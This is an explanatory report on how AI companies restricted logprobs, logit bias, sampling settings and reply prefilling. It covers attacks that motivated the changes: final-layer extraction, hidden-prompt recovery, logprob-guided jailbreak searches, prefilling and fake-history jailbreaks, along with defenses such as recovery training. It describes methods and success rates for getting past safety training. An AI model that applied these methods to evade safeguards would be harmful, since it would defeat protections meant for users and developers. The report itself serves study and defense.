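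Whether this is enough depends on what an attacker wants. At ten times the price, extracting the final layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct would cost about $20,000 instead of the estimated $2,000. That is still small for a company that trains its own models, but a lot for information with no clear use. More recently, Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that logit bias leaks further numerical information about the logits even when an API returns no probabilities, and they proposed a fix.

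### The case for treating the leak as a feature

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently published the same mathematical result in the same month, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their independent discovery supports Carlini and colleagues' view that malicious attackers could have found the weakness too. But Finlayson and colleagues did not think companies needed to fix it, and argued that the leak let customers check what a company was selling them.

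Finlayson and colleagues also published an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension, the kind of figure that OpenAI had asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold. Between 1 and 19 February 2024, they collected almost 6,000 sets of probabilities from the model and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data can only make the dimension look larger. With 504 faulty sets, a hidden dimension of 4,096 would have looked like 4,600.

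The argument that the model's hidden dimension is 4,096 because that is a power of two is weaker than it sounds, since Babbage-002 has a confirmed hidden dimension of 1,536 and two LLaMA models have hidden dimensions of 5,120 and 6,656. The measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 much better than an exact value of 4,096. The researchers inferred from the 4,096 figure that the model had about seven billion active parameters, as most known models of that size do, but noted that the total could be much higher if it used a mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each token.

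The auditing argument depends on the flat space in which a model's logits lie, which Finlayson and colleagues call the model's image. Two models of the same width will almost never have the same image, just as two planes drawn at random will almost never coincide. An auditor who has measured a model's image can therefore check whether a new set of probabilities came from that model without knowing the prompt. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on saved versions of Pythia-70M from different stages of its training, and an output fitted only the version that had produced it.

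By repeating the measurement over time, an auditor could also tell what kind of change a company had made:

| What the auditor observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same image | No update |
| Different logits, same image | A new hidden prompt, or training that left the final layer alone |
| An image that differs by a small, structured amount | Fine-tuning with a small adapter |
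| A completely different image | Full fine-tuning or a new model |

This could reveal an unannounced update, or a company that was selling access to an open-weight model whose licence forbids commercial use. A match is convincing evidence of the latter, but the lack of a match does not rule it out, because a dishonest company could fine-tune the model slightly to avoid one.

Finlayson and colleagues preferred to call the leak a feature because they thought these benefits outweighed the harm. In their view, a competitor who learned the hidden dimension could not use it to build a better model. They warned that removing logit bias would make an API much less useful, and that removing logprobs alone would not be enough. The second warning also applies to OpenAI's solution, because anyone who has measured a model's image can reconstruct each new set of probabilities from about as many values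 as the hidden dimension. For a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 24 times less work. One group could pay for the initial measurement and publish it for everyone else.

Finlayson and colleagues' case is weaker where the same information exposes customers. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, used the low-dimensional structure of a model's probabilities to recover hidden prompts. These prompts may contain confidential instructions from businesses that build products on an API. Finlayson and colleagues knew about this risk but considered it an existing threat that their method only made cheaper to carry out.

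OpenAI blocked the easy way to find a model's image less than two weeks after the researchers last measured GPT-3.5 Turbo, and before their paper came out. The change affected both auditors and attackers, because they sent the same requests.

### Auditing with the logprobs that remain

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that an auditor can tell whether a model has changed from the ordinary list of top logprobs, without needing the model's image. They sent an API the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the logprobs. Logprobs vary a little between identical requests, depending on the hardware and on what other customers are sending at the time, so they repeated the request and averaged the results. They then used a statistical test to check whether two sets of averages differed by more than chance.

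In tests on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, logprob tracking scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect detection. Repeatedly asking a hundred algebra questions scored 0.878, and comparing samples of the model's writing scored 0.670. Hourly checks of one API at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year with logprobs, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the writing samples. Logprob tracking could often detect a single step of fine-tuning, but all three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with small adapters.

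The low price allowed the researchers to monitor 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found likely changes at several providers, including two on the four Azure endpoints they followed. The method cannot identify what changed, since new weights, a new hidden prompt and new server software can all shift the numbers. It is better suited to helping customers decide when to investigate than to proving that a company broke a promise.

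It also depends on companies continuing to return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. Google may be dropping them from its newest models. A customer reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

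### What 20 log-probabilities still reveal

The top-20 list that OpenAI kept after March 2024 can also reveal the number format in which a model computes its logits. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando, Carlini and colleagues (ICLR 2026), showed that one request is enough. Companies choose among formats such as FP32, which uses 32 bits for each number, and BF16, which uses 16 and is faster but less precise.

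For example, suppose a number format could store only multiples of 0.25, and four tokens had logits of 1.25, 0.75, 0 and −0.50. Log-softmax subtracts the same number from each logit, here about 1.976, so the API returns −0.726, −1.226, −1.976 and −2.476. None of these values is a multiple of 0.25, but the gaps between them are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.50, which all are. Adding the right constant to the whole list therefore turns every value back into a multiple of 0.25.

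In real formats, the grid spacing grows with the size of the number, so the researchers searched for a constant that would put all 20 values back on the grid of a particular format. Twenty values computed in a format with a fine grid are very unlikely to all land on a coarser grid by chance. The researchers found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16.

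The format of the logits reveals much less than the final layer. It does not show how the company trained the model or what formats it uses elsewhere in the network, and it is almost useless to an attacker. An auditor could use it to notice that a company had switched to a cheaper way of running a model without telling customers. Unlike the 2024 attack, the method for finding the format needs no logit bias, so OpenAI's separation of logit bias from log-probabilities does not affect it.

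*What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the 20 highest logits were enough to predict, better than chance, details of a model's input that the question had not asked about. An API that returns any logprobs therefore reveals more than the answer. Attackers have also used logprobs to search for jailbreaks.

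## Log-probabilities as a guide for jailbreak searches (2023–2026)

An automated search for a jailbreak tries many versions of an input, and the attacker needs some way to tell which versions are improving. The best-known search in 2023 was GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues described in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It uses the model's weights to compute a gradient, which estimates how each possible change to the input would affect the probability of a compliant answer. Ordinary APIs don't give access to the weights, so they ran the search on open-weight models. Some of the inputs they found also worked on commercial models, often on GPT-3.5 and rarely on Claude 2.

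Logprobs show an API customer whether the last change to an input helped, but not which change to try next, which the gradient can suggest to someone who holds the weights. Suppose one version of an input gives a compliant opening a probability of one in a million, and the next version raises it to one in ten thousand. The customer will almost certainly see a refusal both times, but the logprob, if the API returns it, rises from −13.8 to −9.2. The training loss that Google's API reported to fine-tuning customers helped attackers for the same reason.

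In 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion reported a 100% attack success rate against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4, in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. The same year, in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues got GPT-3.5 to write harmful text that inputs transferred from open models had failed to produce.

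### What each API has exposed

The record of logprob withdrawals does not fit neatly with the idea that these attacks caused them. If they had, the withdrawals should have begun in 2024 and covered the models that the researchers attacked.

| Date | Models | What the customer can read or set | Reason given | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI's chat models | Logprobs of the five likeliest tokens | Not a restriction | Nothing to explain |
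| By March 2024 | OpenAI's chat models | Logprobs of the 20 likeliest tokens, which logit bias no longer affects | Final-layer extraction, according to the researchers | Reported response |
| By March 2024 | Google's models | Limits on combining logprobs with logit bias | Final-layer extraction, according to the researchers | Reported response |
| September 2024 to August 2025 | OpenAI's reasoning models, from o1 to GPT-5 | No logprobs, fixed temperature | None known | Unexplained change |
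| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Logprobs and temperature, only with reasoning switched off | None known | A partial return |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Logprob of the chosen token, with no list of alternatives | None known | Unexplained change, possibly a fault |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | No logprobs, fixed temperature | None known | Unexplained change |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash | Logprobs, but not through every interface | Not yet supported on one interface | Probably an unfinished feature |
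| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash | No logprobs, according to a customer | None known | Unexplained change |
| 2023 to 2026 | Claude | No logprobs | Not a withdrawal | Nothing to explain |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Temperature or top_p, but not both | None known | Unexplained change |
| From April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 and later models | Default sampling settings only | None known | Unexplained change |

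OpenAI's ordinary chat models are the strongest evidence that the company did not respond directly to the jailbreak studies. A month before Andriushchenko and colleagues published, it raised the number of top tokens whose log-probabilities users could see from five to 20. It then released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and Zhang and colleagues could still read log-probabilities from both. If OpenAI had considered jailbreak searches guided by log-probabilities an urgent danger, it probably would not have left them available on its main models for so long.

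OpenAI withheld logprobs for its reasoning models as a group. These models write out intermediate steps, hidden from the customer, before they answer. Requests to GPT-5 for logprobs, or for a temperature other than 1, returned an error. OpenAI then relaxed the rule. Its documentation, quoted on its developer forum in *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api*, allowed temperature, top_p and logprobs on GPT-5.2 when the reasoning effort was "none", which was the default according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*.

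This pattern suggests that the restriction was related to reasoning. By the time a reasoning model starts its answer, the hidden steps have usually determined what it will say, so a logprob of nearly 0 would show mainly that the answer follows from those steps. Logprobs for the hidden steps would reveal text that OpenAI wants to keep from competitors. Either reason could explain the restriction even if jailbreaks played no part, but OpenAI has confirmed neither.

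In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that requests for logprobs on GPT-5.2 had begun to fail even with reasoning switched off. A reply said that GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token but an empty list of alternatives. With reasoning off, there is none to hide, and the list should be as useful as GPT-4.1's. Its absence would hinder both copying and jailbreak searches, but the person who replied thought it was a fault that OpenAI needed to fix.

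A change in defaults added to the confusion. OpenAI promised in *Model guidance* that GPT-5.5 would support every API feature of GPT-5.4, but it raised the default reasoning effort to medium. A developer complained in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that a request that set a temperature but not the reasoning effort worked on GPT-5.4 and failed on GPT-5.5. Another developer, in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, asked for a single table of which GPT-5 models accepted which settings.

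The best available evidence for GPT-6 Astra is a comparison by EvoLink, a vendor, which lists temperature, top_p and logprobs as rejected. OpenAI's guidance for a sister model, GPT-6.1 Sol, is consistent with this. Sol does not support an effort of "none", the setting that made logprobs available on GPT-5.2. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra does support it, so logprobs are possible there but not guaranteed.

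Access to logprobs in Gemini varies by interface as well as by model. Zhang and colleagues obtained them from Gemini 2.0, but in the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a Gemini API customer reported an error saying that Gemini 2.0 Flash did not support them, and had found no explanation. In another thread on the same forum, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin learned that Gemini did not "yet" support logprobs through its OpenAI-compatible interface, which sounds like unfinished work. The absence of logprobs from the newest Gemini models is harder to explain that way, since Google had recommended the feature for classification before leaving it out, but nobody at Google has connected the omission to an attack.

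Anthropic appears never to have returned logprobs, so no attack could have led it to withdraw them. Andriushchenko and colleagues noted their absence in 2024 and attacked Claude partly through prefilling instead. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, as it stood in September 2025, described the logprobs field as always empty. The current version, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, adds that the API ignores requests for logprobs and logit bias. Anthropic may have foreseen the risk, wanted to make its models harder to copy, or not built the feature.

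### Anthropic fixes the sampling settings

Anthropic did withdraw the sampling settings temperature, top_p and top_k, which change how the model draws a token once it has computed the logits. Temperature divides every logit by a chosen number before the softmax. In the four-token example, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits, which raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 59% and lowers the probability of "that" from 8% to 2%. Top_k keeps only the k most likely tokens, so a value of 2 leaves "all" and "the". Top_p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so a value of 0.9 drops only "that".

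According to the 5 August entry in Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 would not accept temperature and top_p in the same request. Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, and later models return an error for any non-default value of temperature, top_p or top_k. In practice, requests must use a temperature of 1 and a top_p of 0.99. In August 2026 Anthropic also removed the three settings from its Python software library, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

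Some customers' software broke. Staff at the code-editor company Cursor confirmed in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400* that their product was still sending Opus 4.7 a temperature setting through Amazon's cloud, although the model no longer accepted one.

Anthropic advises customers to guide the model by prompting instead, and notes that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical answers. Neither statement explains why Anthropic removed the settings.

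A safety motive is possible. Lower temperatures magnify the gaps between scores, which could help someone estimating the scores from sampled replies. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" becomes 1.82 times as likely as "the", up from 1.35 at a temperature of 1. Varying the settings also produces more varied replies to the same harmful request, which makes it more likely that at least one will comply. But Anthropic has not mentioned either concern as a reason.

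Watermarking is another possible reason for fixing the sampling settings. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that software can detect. Anthropic introduced one with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and extended it on 3 November to three older models, including Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 still accepts the sampling settings, and Anthropic warned that its text might lack the watermark if a customer changed them. Fixed settings therefore make the watermark more dependable. However, Anthropic fixed them more than four months before it introduced the watermark, and it has not said that it did so to prepare for watermarking.

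### Estimating a probability by counting

Without logprobs, a customer can still estimate a token's probability by sending the same request many times and counting how often the token appears. If the true probability is p and the customer sends n requests, the typical error of the estimate (its standard error) is:

√[p × (1 − p) / n]

Dividing this by p gives the relative error, r. Solving for n gives the number of requests needed:

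n = (1 − p) / (p × r²)

Estimating a token probability of 1% with a typical relative error of 10% would take 0.99 ÷ (0.01 × 0.01), or 9,900 requests. The customer would expect to see the token 99 times, give or take about 10. About a third of such estimates would be off by more than 10%. Reducing that share to one in twenty would take about 38,000 requests.

| True probability | Logprob | Requests for a 10% relative error |
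|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 100 |
| 10% | −2.30 | 900 |
| 1% | −4.61 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | 99,900 |
| 0.01% | −9.21 | 999,900 |

With an API that returned the logprob, any row of the table would need only one request. Claude Sonnet 5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so a request with a 500-token prompt and a one-token reply costs about a tenth of a cent, and 9,900 of them cost about $10. Measuring one 1% probability for each of a thousand documents would cost about $10,000 by counting and $1 with logprobs.

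On the newer Claude models, estimating a token's probability by counting how often it appears across replies may not work at all for unlikely tokens. The API fixes top_p at 0.99, so it samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the probability. If a model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the API may discard the second, which would then never appear, however many replies are sampled.

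An attacker has to repeat this sampling for every version of an input he tries, and he needs far more requests at the start of a search, when compliant replies are rarest. If a compliant opening has a probability of one in a million, measuring it to within 10% takes about 100 million requests. A cruder estimate would take fewer, but with well under a million requests he would probably not see a single compliant reply. Sending so many harmful requests also makes it easier for a company to notice him and close his account.

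Removing logprobs gives much less protection near the end of a search. An attacker needs only one compliant reply, and can get it without knowing the jailbreak's success rate. If the jailbreak works 1% of the time, this would take about 100 attempts on average. The attacker can also do the early work on an open-weight model, as Zou and colleagues did, and hope that the result transfers. Removing logprobs therefore slows a search on the commercial model itself, especially when its safety training is strong, but does not block other methods.

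### What honest users lose

Honest users have fewer ways around the loss of log-probabilities than attackers do, because they often want the probability itself. A business that sorts documents with a 90% threshold would need about 100 requests per document, instead of one, to estimate a probability near that threshold to within about three percentage points by counting the answers. It could instead ask the model to state its confidence, but the model generates that number like any other text, so it may not match how often the answer is right.

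Researchers use logprobs to study calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are correct. OpenAI found in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but became less so after later training. Outsiders can run similar tests on finished models that return logprobs, but for Claude or GPT-6 Astra they would have to estimate every probability from repeated answers.

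Restricting access to log-probabilities also makes ordinary evaluation less informative. On a multiple-choice question, a model that gives the right answer 51% of the time and one that gives it 99% of the time may both answer correctly when asked once. Log-probabilities would show the difference immediately.

Outside safety testers may lose the most when companies restrict logprobs. Companies answer millions of requests, so a harmful reply that occurs once in 10,000 attempts will reach many users. A tester with logprobs might spot the tendency in a few requests, if the harmful opening appears among the tokens the API lists. Without logprobs, the tester would need about 100,000 requests to see ten examples, and about a million to measure the rate to within 10%. The developer's own staff can still read the probabilities directly.

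## Anthropic ends prefilling of Claude's replies (2024–2026)

Anthropic never returned logprobs, but it offered prefilling, which few of its rivals did. Researchers published a prefilling attack on Claude in April 2024. Anthropic kept the feature for another 22 months, then released Claude Opus 4.6 without it on 5 February 2026. It has not offered prefilling on any new model since.

### Why the first words matter

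Prefilling can defeat a refusal because safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Qi and colleagues measured this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, released in June 2024, and called the problem shallow safety alignment. They compared Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's small open-weight model Gemma-7B-IT with their base models, the pretrained versions without safety training.

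When given the 330 harmful requests from the ten-example study, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". The researchers then prefilled the base models' replies with refusals like these and measured how often the replies were still harmful.

| Prefilled opening | Llama-2-7B base model | Gemma-7B base model |
|---|---|---|
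| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting a base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" made it nearly as safe as a model with safety training. People who write those words rarely go on to help, and a base model has learned that pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore produce a model that passes the usual tests by teaching it little more than how to begin a refusal.

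The probability of a harmful reply is a product of two numbers:

P(harmful reply) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful remainder, given that opening)

Suppose the base model has a 50% chance of opening its reply compliantly and a 90% chance of continuing harmfully after that, so 45% of its replies are harmful. If safety training cuts the chance of a compliant opening to 0.1% but leaves the chance of a harmful continuation unchanged, only 0.09% of replies are harmful. But if a customer prefills the compliant opening, the chance of a harmful reply is 90%.

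To find out whether real models behave like this, the researchers needed harmful answers to the 330 requests. They generated them with a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo from the ten-example study. At each position in these answers, they compared the probabilities that the safety-trained model and its base model gave the next token, using KL divergence:

D = p₁ × ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ × ln(p₂/q₂) + … + pₙ × ln(pₙ/qₙ)

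Here p stands for the safety-trained model's probabilities and q for the base model's. Suppose that at the first position the trained model assigns a probability of 99% to a refusal and 1% to a compliant opening, while the base model assigns them 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.99 × ln(4.95) + 0.01 × ln(0.0125), or about 1.54. It is 0 when the two models give identical probabilities. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over the rest of the answer.

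Qi and colleagues think the training data explains this. People who write example refusals put the refusal first, because nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then declines to finish it. In preference alignment, developers often score the model's own replies. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates the middle of a harmful answer, so developers have almost no such text to penalise.

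### How well prefilling worked

The researchers tested prefilling on Llama-2-7B-Chat by supplying the first tokens of each harmful answer and letting the model continue. The model complied with almost none of the requests without a prefill, 42.1% with five prefilled tokens, and 57.0% with 40, so the first five tokens accounted for about three quarters of the increase.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reported a 100% attack success rate with prefilling on all six Claude models tested, from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That rate came from combining prefilling with a specially written prompt, using only 50 harmful requests and allowing repeated attempts. Claude 2.1 resisted the most and took up to 100 attempts, and GPT-4, which judged the replies, wrongly counted some of Claude 2.1's answers as harmful.

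According to *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024), recent open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 could reject every attempt by popular automated attacks, including GCG, but were still extremely vulnerable to prefilling. This would be expected if their safety training was shallow. GCG searches for an input that makes a compliant opening likely, so a model can resist it by becoming more likely to open with a refusal. Prefilling bypasses that defense because the attacker writes the opening.

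### Training a model to change course

Qi and colleagues proposed training models on "safety recovery examples", each containing a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. Human writers and models would not normally produce such examples because they do not read like natural text.

They could not repeat Meta's safety training, which is not public, so they fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples. Half the time the refusal came at the start, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also trained it to reproduce its original answers to everyday instructions, and gave those four times the weight of the safety examples.

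| Harmful tokens prefilled | Attack success rate, original model | Attack success rate after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training made the model only slightly less useful. The share of its answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also helped against attacks that did not use prefilling. GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Sampling many replies under varied settings, such as the temperature, produced harmful answers to 54.9% of the 330 requests before the training and 11.3% after it.

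These results come from one small model, and the longest prefill tested was well within the range covered in training. A longer one might still have worked. The retrained model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, although it often resisted better than the original.

For fine-tuning, the researchers tried a separate defence. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a hundred harmful examples, its compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and 87.9% after six, and the probabilities of the first few tokens moved the most. They therefore changed the training objective so that a customer's data would have less power over those tokens. The new objective multiplies the usual training push on each token by a weight:

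w = 2 / (1 + rᵝ)

Here r is the token's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the original model, and β sets how strongly the objective resists change at that position. At the start of training r is 1, so the weight is 1 and has no effect. The researchers set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens, so if one of these becomes ten times likelier, its weight falls to 2/101, or about 0.02, and training on it almost stops. They set β to 0.1 for later tokens, so the same increase gives a weight of about 0.89, and training continues nearly as before.

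After training on the same hundred harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 4.6% of requests under this objective, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. After the obedience examples, the figures were 8.1% and 79.5%. The objective lowered honest customers' scores slightly on a database-query task (from 99.1 to 98.5) and more on school mathematics (from 41.7% to 37.4% correct). Only a company that runs the training can impose the objective, so it suits a fine-tuning API but not an open-weight model.

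Later researchers have tried to make safety training affect more of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly the training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe replies. Total suppression was about three times that of a standard method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where shallow training usually has little effect, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The paper credits this for the models' better resistance to prefilling.

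A developer may be able to stop harmful prefilled replies without retraining the model. Chat models use special marker tokens to show where the assistant's reply begins. The experiments in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted these markers again partway through a reply and examined the model's internal activity at that point. Harmful and harmless replies were much easier to tell apart there than at nearby ordinary words, and the difference grew as the reply got longer. A model prefilled past the point where it would usually refuse therefore still seems to contain the information needed to stop. A company could in principle use that signal to detect harmful replies and keep prefilling for other users.

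### From recommendation to removal

Anthropic was still promoting prefilling after the attack became public. The sample code in its guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, uses a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated 20 June 2024, more than two months after Andriushchenko and colleagues published. The guide calls prefilling a "powerful technique" and describes it as unique to Claude. Also in June 2024, Qi and colleagues named Claude's prefilling feature as one that attackers could exploit.

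In January 2025 Anthropic extended prefilling to requests that use tools, which are functions in the customer's software that Claude can call. Ten months later it introduced structured outputs, which make a reply follow a format the customer specifies.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Customers can prefill replies when using tools |
| 14 November 2025 | Structured outputs enter beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 |
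| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 launches, the last new model to accept prefilling |
| 29 January 2026 | Structured outputs leave beta for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 launches without prefilling |
| 17 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 launches without prefilling |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, open only to invited customers, launches without prefilling |
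| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launch without prefilling |
| 7 October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 launches, and the last of Anthropic's model lines loses prefilling |

The Sonnet 4.6 entry is inferred, because Anthropic's release note for that model does not mention prefilling. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* dates the end of support to "Claude 4.6 models" and Mythos Preview. The only 4.6 models it lists are Opus and Sonnet, so the plural has to include Sonnet. The release note for Sonnet 4.6's successor, Claude Sonnet 5, supports this inference. It lists three changes that customers would notice when moving from Sonnet 4.6, and it should have included the loss of prefilling if Sonnet 4.6 had still accepted prefilled replies, but it does not.

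Models older than the 4.6 generation still accept prefilling. By November 2026, the only such models on Anthropic's own API were Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Sonnet 4.5 was due to retire on 30 November. Claude Haiku 3.5 stayed available through Amazon's and Google's clouds after Anthropic withdrew it in February.

### What developers had to change

If a customer prefills a reply on a newer model, the API rejects the whole request with an error. Software that worked on Haiku 4.5 can therefore stop working when its owner changes only the model name. Anthropic warned customers of this when it released Haiku 5.5, in a list of incompatibilities that also included the sampling settings.

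The company recommends a different replacement for each of the ways customers had used prefilling:

| What customers used prefilling for | What Anthropic recommends instead |
|---|---|
| Getting a fixed format such as JSON | Ask for the format, or use structured outputs |
| Sorting texts into categories | A tool that accepts only the valid labels, or structured outputs |
| Skipping introductory remarks | An instruction to answer directly, and removal of any remarks that slip through |
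| Getting past unnecessary refusals | A clear request, since Claude now refuses more appropriately |
| Continuing an interrupted reply | A new message that quotes the end of the reply and asks Claude to continue |
| Reminding Claude of something in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's messages, or information supplied through tools |

For data formats, the replacement works better than prefilling. The customer supplies a schema that lists the fields a reply must contain and the kind of value each can hold. At each step, systems that use schemas usually work out which tokens would fit and exclude the rest before the model draws one. In the four-token example, if only "all" and "your" fitted, their probabilities would rise from 0.44 and 0.15 to 0.75 and 0.25. Prefilling a curly bracket only made JSON very likely, whereas a schema controls the structure up to the last token.

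Developers who chose the tool for sorting texts may have had to change their software twice. Customers could once force Claude to call a particular tool, which guaranteed an answer from the list of labels. Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, all released in September 2026, also reject forced tool calls. Anthropic directs customers who need a guaranteed format to structured outputs or strict tool use. Strict tool use ensures that a tool's inputs match a schema, but Claude still decides whether to call the tool.

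Prefilling is harder to replace for continuing interrupted replies. A customer could send back the unfinished text, and the model continued from the exact token where it had stopped. A model that gets the same text in a new message may repeat a sentence or change its wording at the join. Anthropic also suggests trying again where the delay doesn't matter. For a reply of 10,000 tokens at Sonnet 5's price of $10 per million, that would waste at most 10 cents, so the delay would matter more than the cost to most customers.

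Prefilling for role-play has no exact substitute either. The closest equivalent to prefilling a character's name is now a reminder in the user's message, which works only if the model follows it, whereas the prefilled name was already part of the reply.

### Earlier replies remain open to customers

Anthropic stopped letting customers write the start of Claude's next reply, but customers can still supply the earlier replies in a conversation. Ordinary chat software depends on this because it normally sends the conversation so far with each new request. Customers can also make up those earlier replies.

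Anthropic's safety report on the release of Opus 4.6, the *System Card* (2026), describes tests of "full-turn prefill attacks", in which a user submits a false history where Claude has already cooperated with misuse and then asks it to continue. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was vulnerable to these attacks, though less so than other models. It later began checking for edits to the conversation history on some models.

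If Qi and colleagues are right that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, an invented conversation history should be a weaker attack than a prefilled reply. After a false history, the model still writes its next reply from the first token and can begin with a refusal, which a prefill prevents. On that account, Anthropic removed the version of the attack that safety training is least able to resist.

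Alignment evaluators also rely on inserting replies that a model did not write into its conversation history. For the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic collected real conversations in which Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 had behaved badly. It had Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each respond five times in the same conversations and counted how often the bad behaviour recurred. In long conversations where a user had gradually worn down the model's limits, Opus 4.6 did no better than Opus 4.5. Outsiders can still run tests like this, because the tests require earlier replies written by another model but not a prefilled opening for the new reply.

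Measuring how deep a model's safety training goes requires prefilling. Qi and colleagues prefilled 5, 10, 20 and 40 tokens and counted the harmful continuations. Outsiders can repeat this test on Claude models up to and including the Opus 4.5 generation, but only Anthropic's staff can use it to check whether Opus 4.6 and later models have improved.

Researchers can request continued access to some retired models, including Claude Opus 3, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, through Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, according to the company's release notes. All six models that Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked have left Anthropic's public API, and only Opus 3 is available on request through the program. They thanked Anthropic and its employee Ethan Perez for free access to Claude for their evaluation.

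### Whether the attacks led to the removal

Anthropic has explained the change to developers by saying that models have become more intelligent and better at following instructions, so most uses of prefilling no longer require it. The timing partly supports this, since structured outputs left beta a week before Opus 4.6 was released without prefilling.

This explains why most customers could manage without the feature, but not why Anthropic blocked it for the rest. OpenAI's similar argument for closing fine-tuning was more persuasive because that service also cost money to maintain. Prefilling costs little to run, since a language model continues whatever text it is given.

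Anthropic had good reason to consider prefilling dangerous. It knew about attacks of this kind, and its safety report for Opus 4.6, published the same month it removed prefilling, treated invented replies as a form of misuse. It also knew that customers had used prefilling to get past refusals they considered unnecessary. The same method works against justified refusals, and the API cannot distinguish the two cases using only the prefilled words.

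The 2024 results also suggest that removing prefilling would have been worthwhile on some models. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked Claude without prefilling, by reusing an input that had worked on GPT-4. That input succeeded on all 50 requests against Claude 3 Sonnet, so removing prefilling would not have protected that model. Against Claude 3 Opus, the same input failed on all 50 requests, while prefilling succeeded on all 50.

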